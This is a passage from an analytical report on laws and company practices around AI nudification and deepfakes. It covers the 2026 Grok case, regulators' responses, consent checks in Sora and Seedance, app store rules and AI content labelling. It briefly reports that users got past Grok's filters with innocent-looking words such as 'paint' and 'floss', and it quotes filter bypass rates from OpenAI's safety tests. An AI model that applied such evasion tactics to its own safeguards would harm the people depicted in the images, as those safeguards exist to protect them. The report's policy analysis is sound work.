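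X's own risk reports look damaging on the first issue. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok, even if X claims that it belongs to a different company, because Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission had still not reached a decision by 3 December.

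Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X on 17 February. The Commission leads for the whole EU because X's European company is based in Ireland. It is examining whether X complied with the GDPR's rules on legal grounds, data protection by design and prior risk assessment, so the inquiry could settle whether X had any lawful basis for processing a stranger's photo at a user's request. No decision is publicly known.

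In early January, the Paris prosecutor's office extended an existing criminal investigation of X to Grok's sexual deepfakes, and authorities raided X's Paris offices in early February. Vergnolle cites a March report in Le Monde that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

### Canada's finding on consent

Canada's privacy commissioner opened his case on 15 January and published findings on 11 June. The findings address whether a provider can leave it to users to get consent.

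X and xAI argued that the user who types the prompt is the one collecting and using the depicted person's data, for personal or artistic purposes that the privacy statute does not cover. The commissioner rejected this argument because the companies built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. They therefore needed the depicted person's express consent for a sexualised deepfake, and they had not obtained it.

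The commissioner accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general social network or chatbot. But he found that companies cannot use this difficulty as an excuse when their own business decisions created it. If they cannot verify consent, they have to prevent the pictures. His reasoning has no legal force in Europe, but the Irish authority could reach a similar result under the GDPR, since X will presumably make much the same argument there.

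The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could demonstrate adequate safeguards. They refused, but agreed to annual independent audits and quarterly progress reports. The commissioner can't impose fines or issue binding orders, and used the case to ask Parliament for both powers.

### Blocks in Asia and lawsuits in America

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. The blocks were the quickest measures to hurt the company directly, but they also cut off users who had done nothing wrong.

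In the United States, the federal duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours did not begin until May, so the states moved first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He relied on laws including the state's deepfake statute and its ban on unlawful business practices.

Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary under consumer protection laws on 23 November, AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) reports. Virginia alleges that the companies misled the public about their safeguards and is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. Section 230 should offer the companies little protection because this claim is about their own statements. But the state must prove that those statements were misleading, and a court could find that X merely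 overestimated its filters.

Private plaintiffs have gone further and sued over the images themselves. Several allege that Grok made naked images from photos of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). Their cases raise the unsettled question of whether a provider is responsible for the images its model generates.

xAI has meanwhile sued its own users. The first suit, against a South Carolina man accused of generating child sexual abuse material, came in July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By late November there were at least three. A win against a user would not clear the company, since a court can hold both responsible.

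| Authority | Legal basis | First known step | Days after 31 December surge | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Criminal law | Existing investigation extended to Grok, by 2 January | 2 or fewer | No trial known |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Letter to X, 5 January | 5 | Open; no provisional finding |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Order to keep documents, 8 January | 8 | Open |
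| Indonesia, Malaysia | National internet rules | Blocks, 10 and 11 January | 10–11 | Access restored |
| California | Deepfake and business laws | Investigation, 14 January | 14 | Demand that xAI stop; no ruling known |
| Canada | Federal privacy law | Investigation, 15 January | 15 | Breach found; no fine possible |
| Information Commissioner's Office | UK data protection law | Investigation open by 3 February | 34 or fewer | No decision known |
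| Ireland | GDPR | Inquiry notified to X, 16 February | 47 | No decision known |
| Virginia, Oregon | Consumer protection laws | Lawsuits, 23 November | 327 | Pending |

### Did the safeguards fail, or did xAI leave them out?

xAI says hostile users got around safeguards that were already in place. The company told the Canadian commissioner that people had used innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss" to get past its filters. It also says that its rules always prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

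Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". In his view, limiting the function to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The evidence mostly favours the critics. Some users surely evaded filters, but Conger and colleagues describe many who simply asked Grok to remove a woman's clothes. xAI had also considered the danger beforehand in its privacy assessment, where it mentioned photorealistic images made for sexual exploitation but rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. It did not assess @Grok separately, reasoning that the account was just another way to use the same service. This ignored the difference between showing a picture to one user and posting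 it under the victim's own photo.

None of this proves that xAI wanted Grok to make the pictures. A company in a hurry could have made the same mistakes, and American courts have not yet tested Virginia's allegations.

### What made the company change Grok?

X limited the function to subscribers on 8 January, the day before Ofcom's deadline, and extended the limits to everyone on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its case. The threat of penalties may therefore have influenced both decisions. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, too late to explain the first restrictions, but the blocks may have hastened the wider ones. X also chose where to block the function based on whether the pictures were illegal there, which is the clearest sign that the law influenced the design.

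Publicity peaked in the same fortnight, so the dates alone are not enough to separate its effect from the law's. The company restricted the public account first and apparently left the private app more permissive. This would make sense whether it was worried about embarrassment or about Ofcom, whose powers cover X but not the app. The attention was also not purely harmful to X. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the pictures.

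App stores may have added pressure. On 9 January three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed available. Grok's legal risks also gave investors a reason to care. Months after the first restrictions, SpaceX put those risks at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing, according to Clubic.

The Canadian case is better evidence that a regulator can influence xAI even if it can't fine the company. xAI reported its later safeguards in reply to the commissioner's preliminary findings, though it may have planned some of them anyway. It rejected the one recommendation that would have taken the product offline.

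### From Grok to the EU's ban

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, mainly to simplify and postpone some duties. The proposal did not ban nudifying tools. After the Grok pictures spread, the European Parliament and the member states' governments added a ban while negotiating the amendments. The bill was already under way, which helps explain how the ban could apply by 2 December 2026, less than a year after the pictures spread.

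Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. She has a good case about X, because a competent risk assessment in 2025 should have covered Grok. But a small, independent nudifier site isn't attached to a very large platform, so it has no duty to assess systemic risks. The new ban covers such sites as well as Grok's private app.

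The ban would not have covered all the images that caused the outcry. Many of the pictures counted in the estimates showed people in bikinis or underwear, and the ban applies only to more explicit images.

### Why China had no Grok case

The episode did not test China's rules. China has blocked X, formerly Twitter, since 2009, so people there could not ordinarily use the @Grok account, though some presumably reached it through software that evades the block. Providers must also register a generative AI service before offering it to the Chinese public, and there is no sign that xAI registered Grok.

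A Chinese platform with a similar function would have had to verify its users' identities, review their requests and label the results. Those duties might have deterred people from undressing strangers in public threads, but no comparable case shows how well they would have worked with millions of requests. Blocking Grok gave Chinese people limited protection, since people in other countries could still upload photos of them.

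## How do companies check that the person has consented?

Most providers do not check. They tell users in their terms of service to get permission, and some add a consent checkbox. Instead of checking consent, others refuse to depict public figures or reject every photo of a real person. Only verified consent, usually a live recording of the person's face and voice, gives the provider evidence from the person depicted. OpenAI built its Sora video app around such a recording in September 2025. By March 2026 it had added a checkbox option for people who had never made a recording, and in April it closed the app.

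### Terms of service in ChatGPT and Gemini

To make the joke film scene in ChatGPT, the user uploads the colleague's portrait and types a request. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using another person's likeness without their permission, creating non-consensual intimate imagery and misleading people through impersonation, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document for its video model. Filters screen the request and the result, but nobody asks the colleague whether they consent.

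A user who doesn't have the person's permission is therefore breaking OpenAI's rules but will usually still get the film scene. They will probably get the fake advertisement too, unless the request shows that the endorsement is false. The filters should block the nude image.

Google's general policy for its AI tools, which covers Gemini, prohibits using personal data or biometrics without "legally required" consent. Users have to work out for themselves when the law requires consent, which varies by country.

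Companies give somewhat more attention to the consent of public figures. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much better image generator in March 2025, it let users depict adult public figures but allowed those figures to opt out. An opt-out suits a politician with a press office but does little for an office worker, who has no reason to expect that someone will make a picture of them.

### Sora: from a live recording to a checkbox

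When OpenAI released the original Sora in December 2024, only a small group of testers could use people's likenesses, according to the company's *Sora is here*. The Sora app, released in September 2025, opened the feature to anyone with an invitation, starting in the United States and Canada.

People enrolled their likeness in OpenAI's Sora app by making a short video and audio recording in the app. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) explains that the recording both verified the person's identity and captured their likeness. The company first called this likeness a cameo and later a character. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that people had to follow a series of instructions while recording. This made it harder to enrol somebody else with an old clip of them.

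The enrolled person then decided who could use the likeness, from nobody else to everyone on Sora, and could withdraw permission at any time. OpenAI promised in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that they could see and delete any video containing their likeness, including other users' unpublished drafts. After criticism over abusive deepfakes, OpenAI also let people exclude political content or particular words, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora*.

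Users could not depict people who had not enrolled. At launch the app did not accept photos with people in them, so it would have rejected the colleague's portrait. OpenAI later let users turn pets and toys, but not people, into reusable characters from a short clip (eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*). Including people would have let users bypass the live recording.

Even so, people who let others use their face may still object to what is made with it. The journalist Katie Notopoulos allowed everyone to use her likeness and found that a stranger had made a video of her pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of women with large pregnant bellies. Willison, in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, doubts that any filter could recognise the enormous variety of fetishes. The EU's rule that consent must be specific to each piece of generated content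 addresses this problem, but it covers only intimate images, and Notopoulos's video probably wasn't one.

#### The checkbox and the closure

OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, describes a second route. Users could upload photos of family and friends "after attesting that they have consent from people featured", and the person in the photo no longer had to enrol. OpenAI gave only people with characters the right to see drafts, delete videos and revoke access, so the colleague would have had none of these rights.

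In exchange, OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to videos of enrolled people, and even stricter ones if anyone in the photo looked young. It also watermarked every such video that a user shared.

OpenAI announced the end of Sora the next day. The app closed on 26 April, and the company scheduled the version that other developers could build into their products to end on 24 September. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* mentioned falling popularity and quoted a spokesperson's explanation, which attributed the decision to the company's priorities and the growing demand for computing power. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped its plans to bring video generation into ChatGPT. Nothing in these explanations suggests that verified consent made the product fail.

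Sora's closure exposed a weakness in managing consent through an app. OpenAI promises in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to delete users' data permanently, which should include the enrolment recordings. But it cannot delete videos that users had already downloaded, and enrolled people can no longer use the app to find them.

### Seedance 2.0: refusing real faces

By contrast, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the video model Seedance 2.0, tightened its rules within days. In early February 2026, a tester at the Chinese video company MediaStorm found that the model could produce a person's voice from a photo of their face, without a voice sample. On 9 February, the operators of Jimeng, the Chinese app that offers the model, stopped accepting "real-human-like photos or videos" as material for the model to copy from (TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns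 facial photos into personal voices* (2026)).

The operators cited user feedback and a healthy creative environment as reasons for stopping uploads of human photos. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) does not accept this as an explanation and interprets the change as an attempt to get ahead of the risks. Chinese law gives ByteDance a plausible motive, since prompting the user under Article 14 does not give the company the consent it needs to process a face itself.

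Jimeng and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, also introduced a live check in which users record their own image and voice. This let users appear in videos themselves, but they could not upload the colleague's portrait. The wording "real-human-like" suggests that the filter also rejects realistic faces that AI invented.

Rejecting photos protects private people better than famous ones. A model that has learned a celebrity's face in training can draw it from a name or description, without an uploaded photo. Clips of users playing basketball with LeBron James were among those that spread when the model came out, according to Sixth Tone. To protect celebrities, a provider also has to filter requests and results. The Next Web (2026) cites tests in which creative prompts still produced characters that resembled a real person without quite matching them.

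### Do the rules change at the border?

OpenAI's published consent rules for Sora were the same in every country but differed by product. In October 2025, people could enrol their own faces in OpenAI's app. The version for outside developers rejected every input image with a human face, according to *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), a notice from Flora, a company that used that version. OpenAI could watch its own app more closely than other companies' products.

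ByteDance introduced its limits in China and also restricted realistic faces for the model's international release. It suspended that release in March after Hollywood studios sent legal demands over copyright (Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026)). By the end of the month, the international rollout was under way, with watermarks. It is unclear whether the limits on faces are the same everywhere.

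X blocked Grok from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing in places where such pictures are illegal. The block costs the company little, but it depends on where the user is, not where the person in the photo is. A user in a country that allows these pictures can still upload a photo of someone in a country that bans them.

### What verification costs

To verify consent, a provider has to collect data more sensitive than the photo being edited. An enrolment recording captures the person's voice and moving face, rather than one expression from one angle, so a thief could use it for a convincing impersonation. In Illinois, however, enrolment would be a convenient time to obtain the written release that the state's biometric law requires.

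Dead people cannot enrol to give consent. OpenAI initially let Sora users depict historical figures, and stopped videos of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate complained. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami Law Review, criticises the company for making individuals and estates search for misuse that it could have prevented. Requiring everyone depicted to enrol would have protected King's family from those videos, but it would also stop a woman from animating a portrait of her late grandmother, unless the provider let relatives consent on a dead person's behalf.

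Bystanders are a more ordinary problem. If a holiday photo shows six strangers behind the user's friend, the provider cannot ask the strangers for a recording. It can reject the photo, blur the strangers or ignore them. Ignoring them is sensible if the edit leaves them in the background, but the provider then needs software to decide who counts as a subject.

For the joke film scene, the colleague would have to install the app, make the recording and give the user permission. Most people would not do all that for a brief joke, and a surprise birthday picture would be impossible because the person pictured has to take part. Verification also has limits where the stakes are highest. A live check can confirm who is in front of the camera, but not whether an abusive partner forced them to take part.

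### The dispute over lighter checks

OpenAI defended the checkbox by arguing that people want to make videos from photos of those close to them, and that strict filters can prevent the serious harm. The claim about filters has some support from the company's tests, which used thousands of prompts that testers had written to get past the safeguards. For sexual content involving a real person's likeness, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of the unsafe videos and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones.

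A filter that blocks 98.4% of attempts gives less protection against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1.6% chance of success, a user who tried 50 times would have a 55% chance of getting at least one video through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI penalised users for violations, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher, because a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it. The tests were done before OpenAI allowed photo uploads and tightened the filters for them.

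Critics object that the checkbox puts the burden on the wrong person. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that advocacy groups and academics warned about non-consensual images from Sora before it closed. Performers and their agents wanted companies to get permission first, and one performer told MPR News (2025) that she would hate to have her image out there without her permission. In Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall is more worried about the "personal, moral, emotional harms" when a model imitates identifiable people than about commercial losses.

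The critics have the better argument for intimate pictures, where one failure can do lasting damage and few people have a legitimate reason to skip the check. Canada's privacy commissioner similarly found in the Grok case that companies unable to verify consent must prevent such pictures. OpenAI's position is more persuasive for the joke film scene, since requiring a recording would block a lot of harmless fun to prevent minor wrongs. The fake advertisement falls between these cases and is harder to judge, because the provider usually can't know that the user intends to publish the picture as an endorsement.

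### Measured against Chinese and European law

China's Article 14 covers every kind of face edit, but it only requires companies to prompt users to get the person's consent. Recital 12 of the EU's amendment is stricter but covers only intimate images, and it treats tools intended for such images differently from general tools.

| Design | Article 14 (China) | Recital 12: tool intended for intimate images | Recital 12: general tool |
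|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Doubtful; users may never see the clause | Fails | Not enough alone |
| Consent checkbox | Sufficient, if it also tells users to notify the person | Fails | Not enough alone |
| Refusing public figures | Prompt still needed for everyone else | Fails | Protects only the famous |
| Refusing all real faces | Little left to prompt about | Would defeat the tool's purpose | Strong, if the filter works |
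| Live recording | More than required, though users editing others still need the prompt | Best fit, if the person approves each picture | Strong, together with content filters |

Sora's checkbox had users attest that they had consent. It would have needed a small change to satisfy China's Article 14, which also requires the provider to tell users to notify the person whose face they are editing. Sora's recording would have needed a bigger change to work for a European tool for intimate images, because someone who gives friends standing permission to use their face has not consented to a particular nude image. The provider would have to show that person each request and wait for their approval.

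ChatGPT and Gemini can presumably keep such light consent rules because the EU's ban requires general tools to block intimate images adequately, but doesn't require them to ask for consent.

### App stores as private regulators

Apple and Google can remove a developer's app even if no regulator can find the developer, but they have not always done so. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nudifiers in both stores. A month later, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, reported that searches for words such as "nudify" and "undress" still returned them. The stores were also running advertisements for similar apps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026).

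Some developers hide nudification functions from app reviewers. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. The apps posed as language tutors or workout coaches. Once installed, an app sent details such as the user's location and language to a server, which determined whether the explicit version appeared. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's services appeared to be one trigger. An Apple reviewer who opened the app directly could see only the language lessons.

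Apple revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, compares the new text with Apple's announcement and finds that they differ. In the announcement, Apple says that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images. The guideline itself, number 1.2, lists such imagery among the challenges of apps with user-made content, and names AI creation apps as an example. It then requires the same four safeguards as before:

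- a filter for objectionable material;
- a way to report it, with timely responses;
- a way to block abusive users;
- published contact details.

None of these involves asking the depicted person. An app with a consent checkbox, or no consent step, can comply if its filter works and its developer removes what people report. The new wording mostly does not cover the film scene or the fake advertisement.

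Apple's new guideline 2.5.19 restates the ban on apps that behave differently after review. Developers who don't fix violations after a notice can lose the app and their account. Under a June revision, Apple can keep an app out of the store until the developer shows improvements, or remove it immediately for egregious or repeated behaviour (MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026)).

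Tsai, a software developer, is sceptical because Apple admits that its rules already prohibited these apps. He thinks app review can only punish a bait-and-switch afterwards, not prevent it. That seems right for apps whose servers control what they show, although Apple could catch more of them if its reviewers installed apps through their advertisements, as customers do.

Stricter enforcement can also penalise the wrong developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, described an AI photo app developer whose termination letter named no app, date or screenshot. Shoemaker wrote the guidelines to be vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps, but he now calls the vagueness a trap for developers who can lose every app they own. The maker of another AI photo editor asked for help in *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's developer forum, after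 Apple accused it of repeatedly trying to evade review. The developer thought the app's "kiss" and "hug" templates might be a problem. Apple's concern about them would be understandable, since a template that makes two people kiss needs the consent of both, and the user may be neither of them.

Article 13 of China's Deep Synthesis Provisions, in AGORA's English text, requires app stores to review these apps before listing them, check their security assessments and registrations, and warn, suspend or remove those that break the rules. Apple's guidelines apply in many more countries, but Apple can rewrite them at any time, and the colleague has no right to make the company enforce them.

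## Are the labels attached, and do they stay attached?

Many AI-made pictures reach viewers without a label. Some tools never add a mark, and platforms delete or ignore many of the marks that other tools add. In September 2026 researchers uploaded files from ten well-known tools to four large platforms. Nearly every file carried a machine-readable mark, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads. A third of the realistic fakes that users had posted on sensitive subjects had a label. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for China. Observers there still found unlabelled AI videos nine months after the labelling rules took effect.

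Almost all of these tests used pictures and videos generated from written prompts, not edited photos of real people. Small face-swap apps and nudifiers probably do worse than the tools tested.

### Which tools mark their pictures?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They asked the tools for a harmless picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually Donald Trump in a McDonald's, then searched the files for marks. Nineteen tools (38%) added a machine-readable mark, but five did so only in some pictures. Nine (18%) could add a visible label, but five of those let the user switch it off or pay to avoid it, so only four (8%) labelled every picture.

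The results differ widely by the provider's country:

| Provider's country | Tools tested | Machine-readable mark in at least some pictures | Visible label, at least as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| EU countries | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mainland China | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face, no country given | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The test took place before China's labelling Measures took effect in September 2025. It also covered only apps found in Google's or Apple's app store, which are probably aimed at customers abroad, so the zero for China is weak evidence about the tools people use in China.

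The type of company may matter more than its nationality. Eight of the ten providers that ran their own models, such as Google and Adobe, marked their pictures. Only three of the 15 that offered an unnamed model under their own brand did so.

Many developers add their mark with separate software after the model generates a picture, so the mark is often missing when another company runs the same model. OpenAI marked videos from its Sora app, but its version for outside developers added neither a visible watermark nor signed metadata, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Anyone running an open-weight model at home can also produce unmarked pictures.

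Marking has since become more common, at least among the big tools. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular tools on 21 September 2026, and 15 of the files carried a machine-readable mark. Those 15 included files from CapCut and Kling, which belong to Chinese companies. The other two came from Luma, which used only a visible watermark. Marking may still be less common among the smaller apps in the 2025 sample.

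Even a provider that marks its pictures may miss a small edit. According to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, are too small for its invisible watermark, SynthID, to label and detect. A changed face in the back row of a group photo might also be too small.

#### Can anyone read the marks?

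In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 large providers of AI tools. Seven appeared to have none. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own tool.

The results came out ten days after the Californian and European duties began, so some providers may have added or improved detectors since. Indicator also counted 82 companies that had agreed to offer a detector by signing the providers' section of the EU's Code of Practice.

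### What do platforms do with a marked file?

In October 2025 The Washington Post posted a Sora video on eight social platforms. The video carried Content Credentials, signed metadata standardised by an industry coalition called C2PA, and all eight platforms removed them. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to click to open.

Indicator published a larger test the same month. It put 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%), and Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own tools.

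Later tests found more labels:

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 (over 200 files) | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 (59 uploads) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Instagram also labelled all five files from those three companies in September, so it had very probably improved.

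Whether a file got a label depended heavily on which tool had made it. In the September test, the platforms labelled all seven uploads from Google's Gemini but only one of seven from Kling. TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI, although OpenAI's files carried more kinds of mark than any other tool's.

IPTC (2026) attributes the March results to mismatched formats. Meta's AI tool wrote a simple entry in the photo's ordinary metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs inside Content Credentials. Instagram apparently read only the first format and LinkedIn only the second. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the more complex version that Google used. IPTC recommends that every tool write both formats. So a face-editing tool can comply with the marking rules and still produce a picture that half the platforms treat as an ordinary photo.

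Some labels are also easy to miss. In 10,722 public posts from the four platforms, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. The rest appeared only in the post's description.

#### Fakes that users posted

Labelling rates are lower for users' posts than for test files, which come straight from the tool. A user's file may have been edited, screenshotted or shared on another platform first, or it may come from a tool that never marked it.

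Rijsbosch and colleagues collected the 10,722 posts at the end of August 2026 by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", as well as five words about AI, and examined a random 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts from the searches on sensitive subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, using the EU's wide definition. Fourteen of the 43 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true labelling rate for such deepfakes could be anywhere from about 20% to 48% from sampling error alone.

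Among the deepfakes in the sample of 500 that had a view count, the median was 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. If those were less likely to carry a label, the true labelling rate is even lower.

### Which marks survive?

Metadata rarely survives an upload. Platforms often delete it automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, since it can also record where someone took a photo. A screenshot also lacks the original metadata, because the phone creates a new file.

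Invisible watermarks survive better. After their September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts from the platforms where they could. Most of the original marks had gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still find their own companies' marks. The platforms had processed these files as usual, so the test was realistic, but only three of the ten tools used SynthID, too few for a reliable detection rate.

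In a laboratory test reported in *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) cropped watermarked pictures to a tenth of their content. Their detector still identified more than 90% of them, at a setting that would wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked picture in a million. That figure applies to their own watermark, which researchers at Meta helped to develop, not to SynthID.

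In the summer of 2026, Google's SynthID watermark helped expose a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell. The watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This one success does not show how often the watermark fails. Qian (2026) notes in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* that strong compression can destroy invisible watermarks while the picture still looks fine.

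SynthID now covers a large share of AI pictures. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026, and Google said that spring that people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with its tools (Ars Technica, *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*, 2026). But even a durable watermark can't help identify pictures from nudifiers that don't add one.

### How do platforms explain the gaps?

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the October 2025 results. They told Indicator that AI labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google similarly told The Washington Post that adoption of Content Credentials would take time. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to create the standard, said that many platforms read the data for internal purposes without showing it to users.

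Critics think the platforms have not tried hard enough. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to adopt the C2PA standard immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

The later tests partly support both sides. Labelling improved, as the companies had promised, but Instagram's jump within six months suggests it could have read many of these marks much earlier. Progress has also been uneven. IPTC reported that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March, but in September YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

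Platforms have a better excuse for not labelling a file that carries no mark, because they have to guess from the picture itself whether AI was used. The EU's Code of Practice does not require even AI providers to offer this kind of detection. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), it is optional because the technology is not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements.

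### Labels on Chinese platforms

Under Chinese law, platforms are supposed to check unmarked files for traces of AI. But ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*, from early 2026, describes abundant unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media. In early June, Qian still found many on WeChat's video channels and on Xiaohongshu (Rednote), a photo and video platform. Neither author counted a sample, so their reports cannot show even roughly what share of AI content Chinese platforms label, or how Douyin compares with WeChat.

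Foreign tools explain part of the gap. Clips from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo were popular in China, but only Chinese providers have to write the metadata entry that Chinese platforms look for. ChinaTalk adds that platforms compete fiercely for users and that none wants to be the strictest.

Chinese providers have commercial reasons to leave out the visible label. Qian reports that ByteDance's Jimeng puts the visible label on free users' pictures but offers paying users files without it. The labelling Measures allow such files on request. A user who wants to deceive viewers may therefore only have to pay for a subscription.

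Xiaohongshu has been stricter than most platforms, perhaps because automated accounts threaten the personal exchanges that attract people to it. In February 2026, after users complained about videos impersonating public figures, it said it would limit the reach of AI posts that their creators had not labelled (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). From January to April it acted against nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts, according to Qian, but it is hard to judge its success without knowing how many it missed.

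The regulator also penalised three platforms in April for labelling failures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). In May it ordered platforms to make users choose a label before they can publish a short video (Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026)). This requirement relies on users' honesty, as a consent checkbox does.

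### Real photos with AI labels

Stricter detection can also put AI labels on work that people made without AI. Qian reports that users of Xiaohongshu and the microblogging site Weibo complain about platforms flagging text they wrote, and that some digital artists now livestream their drawing to prove they did it themselves.

A label can mislead even when a platform reads a photo's AI marker correctly. In 2024, photographers complained that Instagram had labelled real photos "Made with AI" when they had only retouched them. Their editing software had recorded a small use of AI, and Meta applied the same label to these photos as to entirely AI-generated scenes. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July.

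Detectors that analyse the picture itself make a different kind of mistake, which matters most when AI edits are rare. Suppose a platform receives 9 million photos a day, the number of daily posts Qian gives for Xiaohongshu, and 1% of them are AI edits. That makes 90,000 photos with AI edits and 8.91 million without. Qian also cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but only 55% on real photos with AI edits in one part.

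- If the detector catches 55% of the edited photos, it correctly labels 49,500.
- If it wrongly flags 1% of the real photos, it puts a false label on 89,100.

About 64% of the labels would then be wrong. Even if the detector caught 91% of the edits, it would correctly label only 81,900 photos, fewer than the 89,100 it would label falsely. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the detector instead flagged only 0.1% of real photos, it would produce 8,910 false labels, about 15% of all labels.

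The shares of edited photos and false alarms in this example are assumptions, not measurements of Xiaohongshu. If 10% of the photos were edited, a detector with the original error rates would put about 14% of its labels on real photos. To judge a detector, a platform therefore has to know how common AI edits are among the photos it checks, as well as how accurate the detector is.

It is hard to measure how often platforms make this mistake, because researchers may not know which photos are real. In their sample, Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts with an AI label but no clear signs of AI. The platforms may have been wrong, or they may have read a mark that the researchers could not see.

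People whose real photos get an AI label often have no formal way to contest it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found an appeal procedure for such cases only at Pinterest and Vimeo. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that YouTube has since introduced its own detection system and lets creators remove the labels that system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals. That distinction is sensible, although someone who posts an unmarked fake can also remove a correct label.

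## Do labels change what viewers believe?

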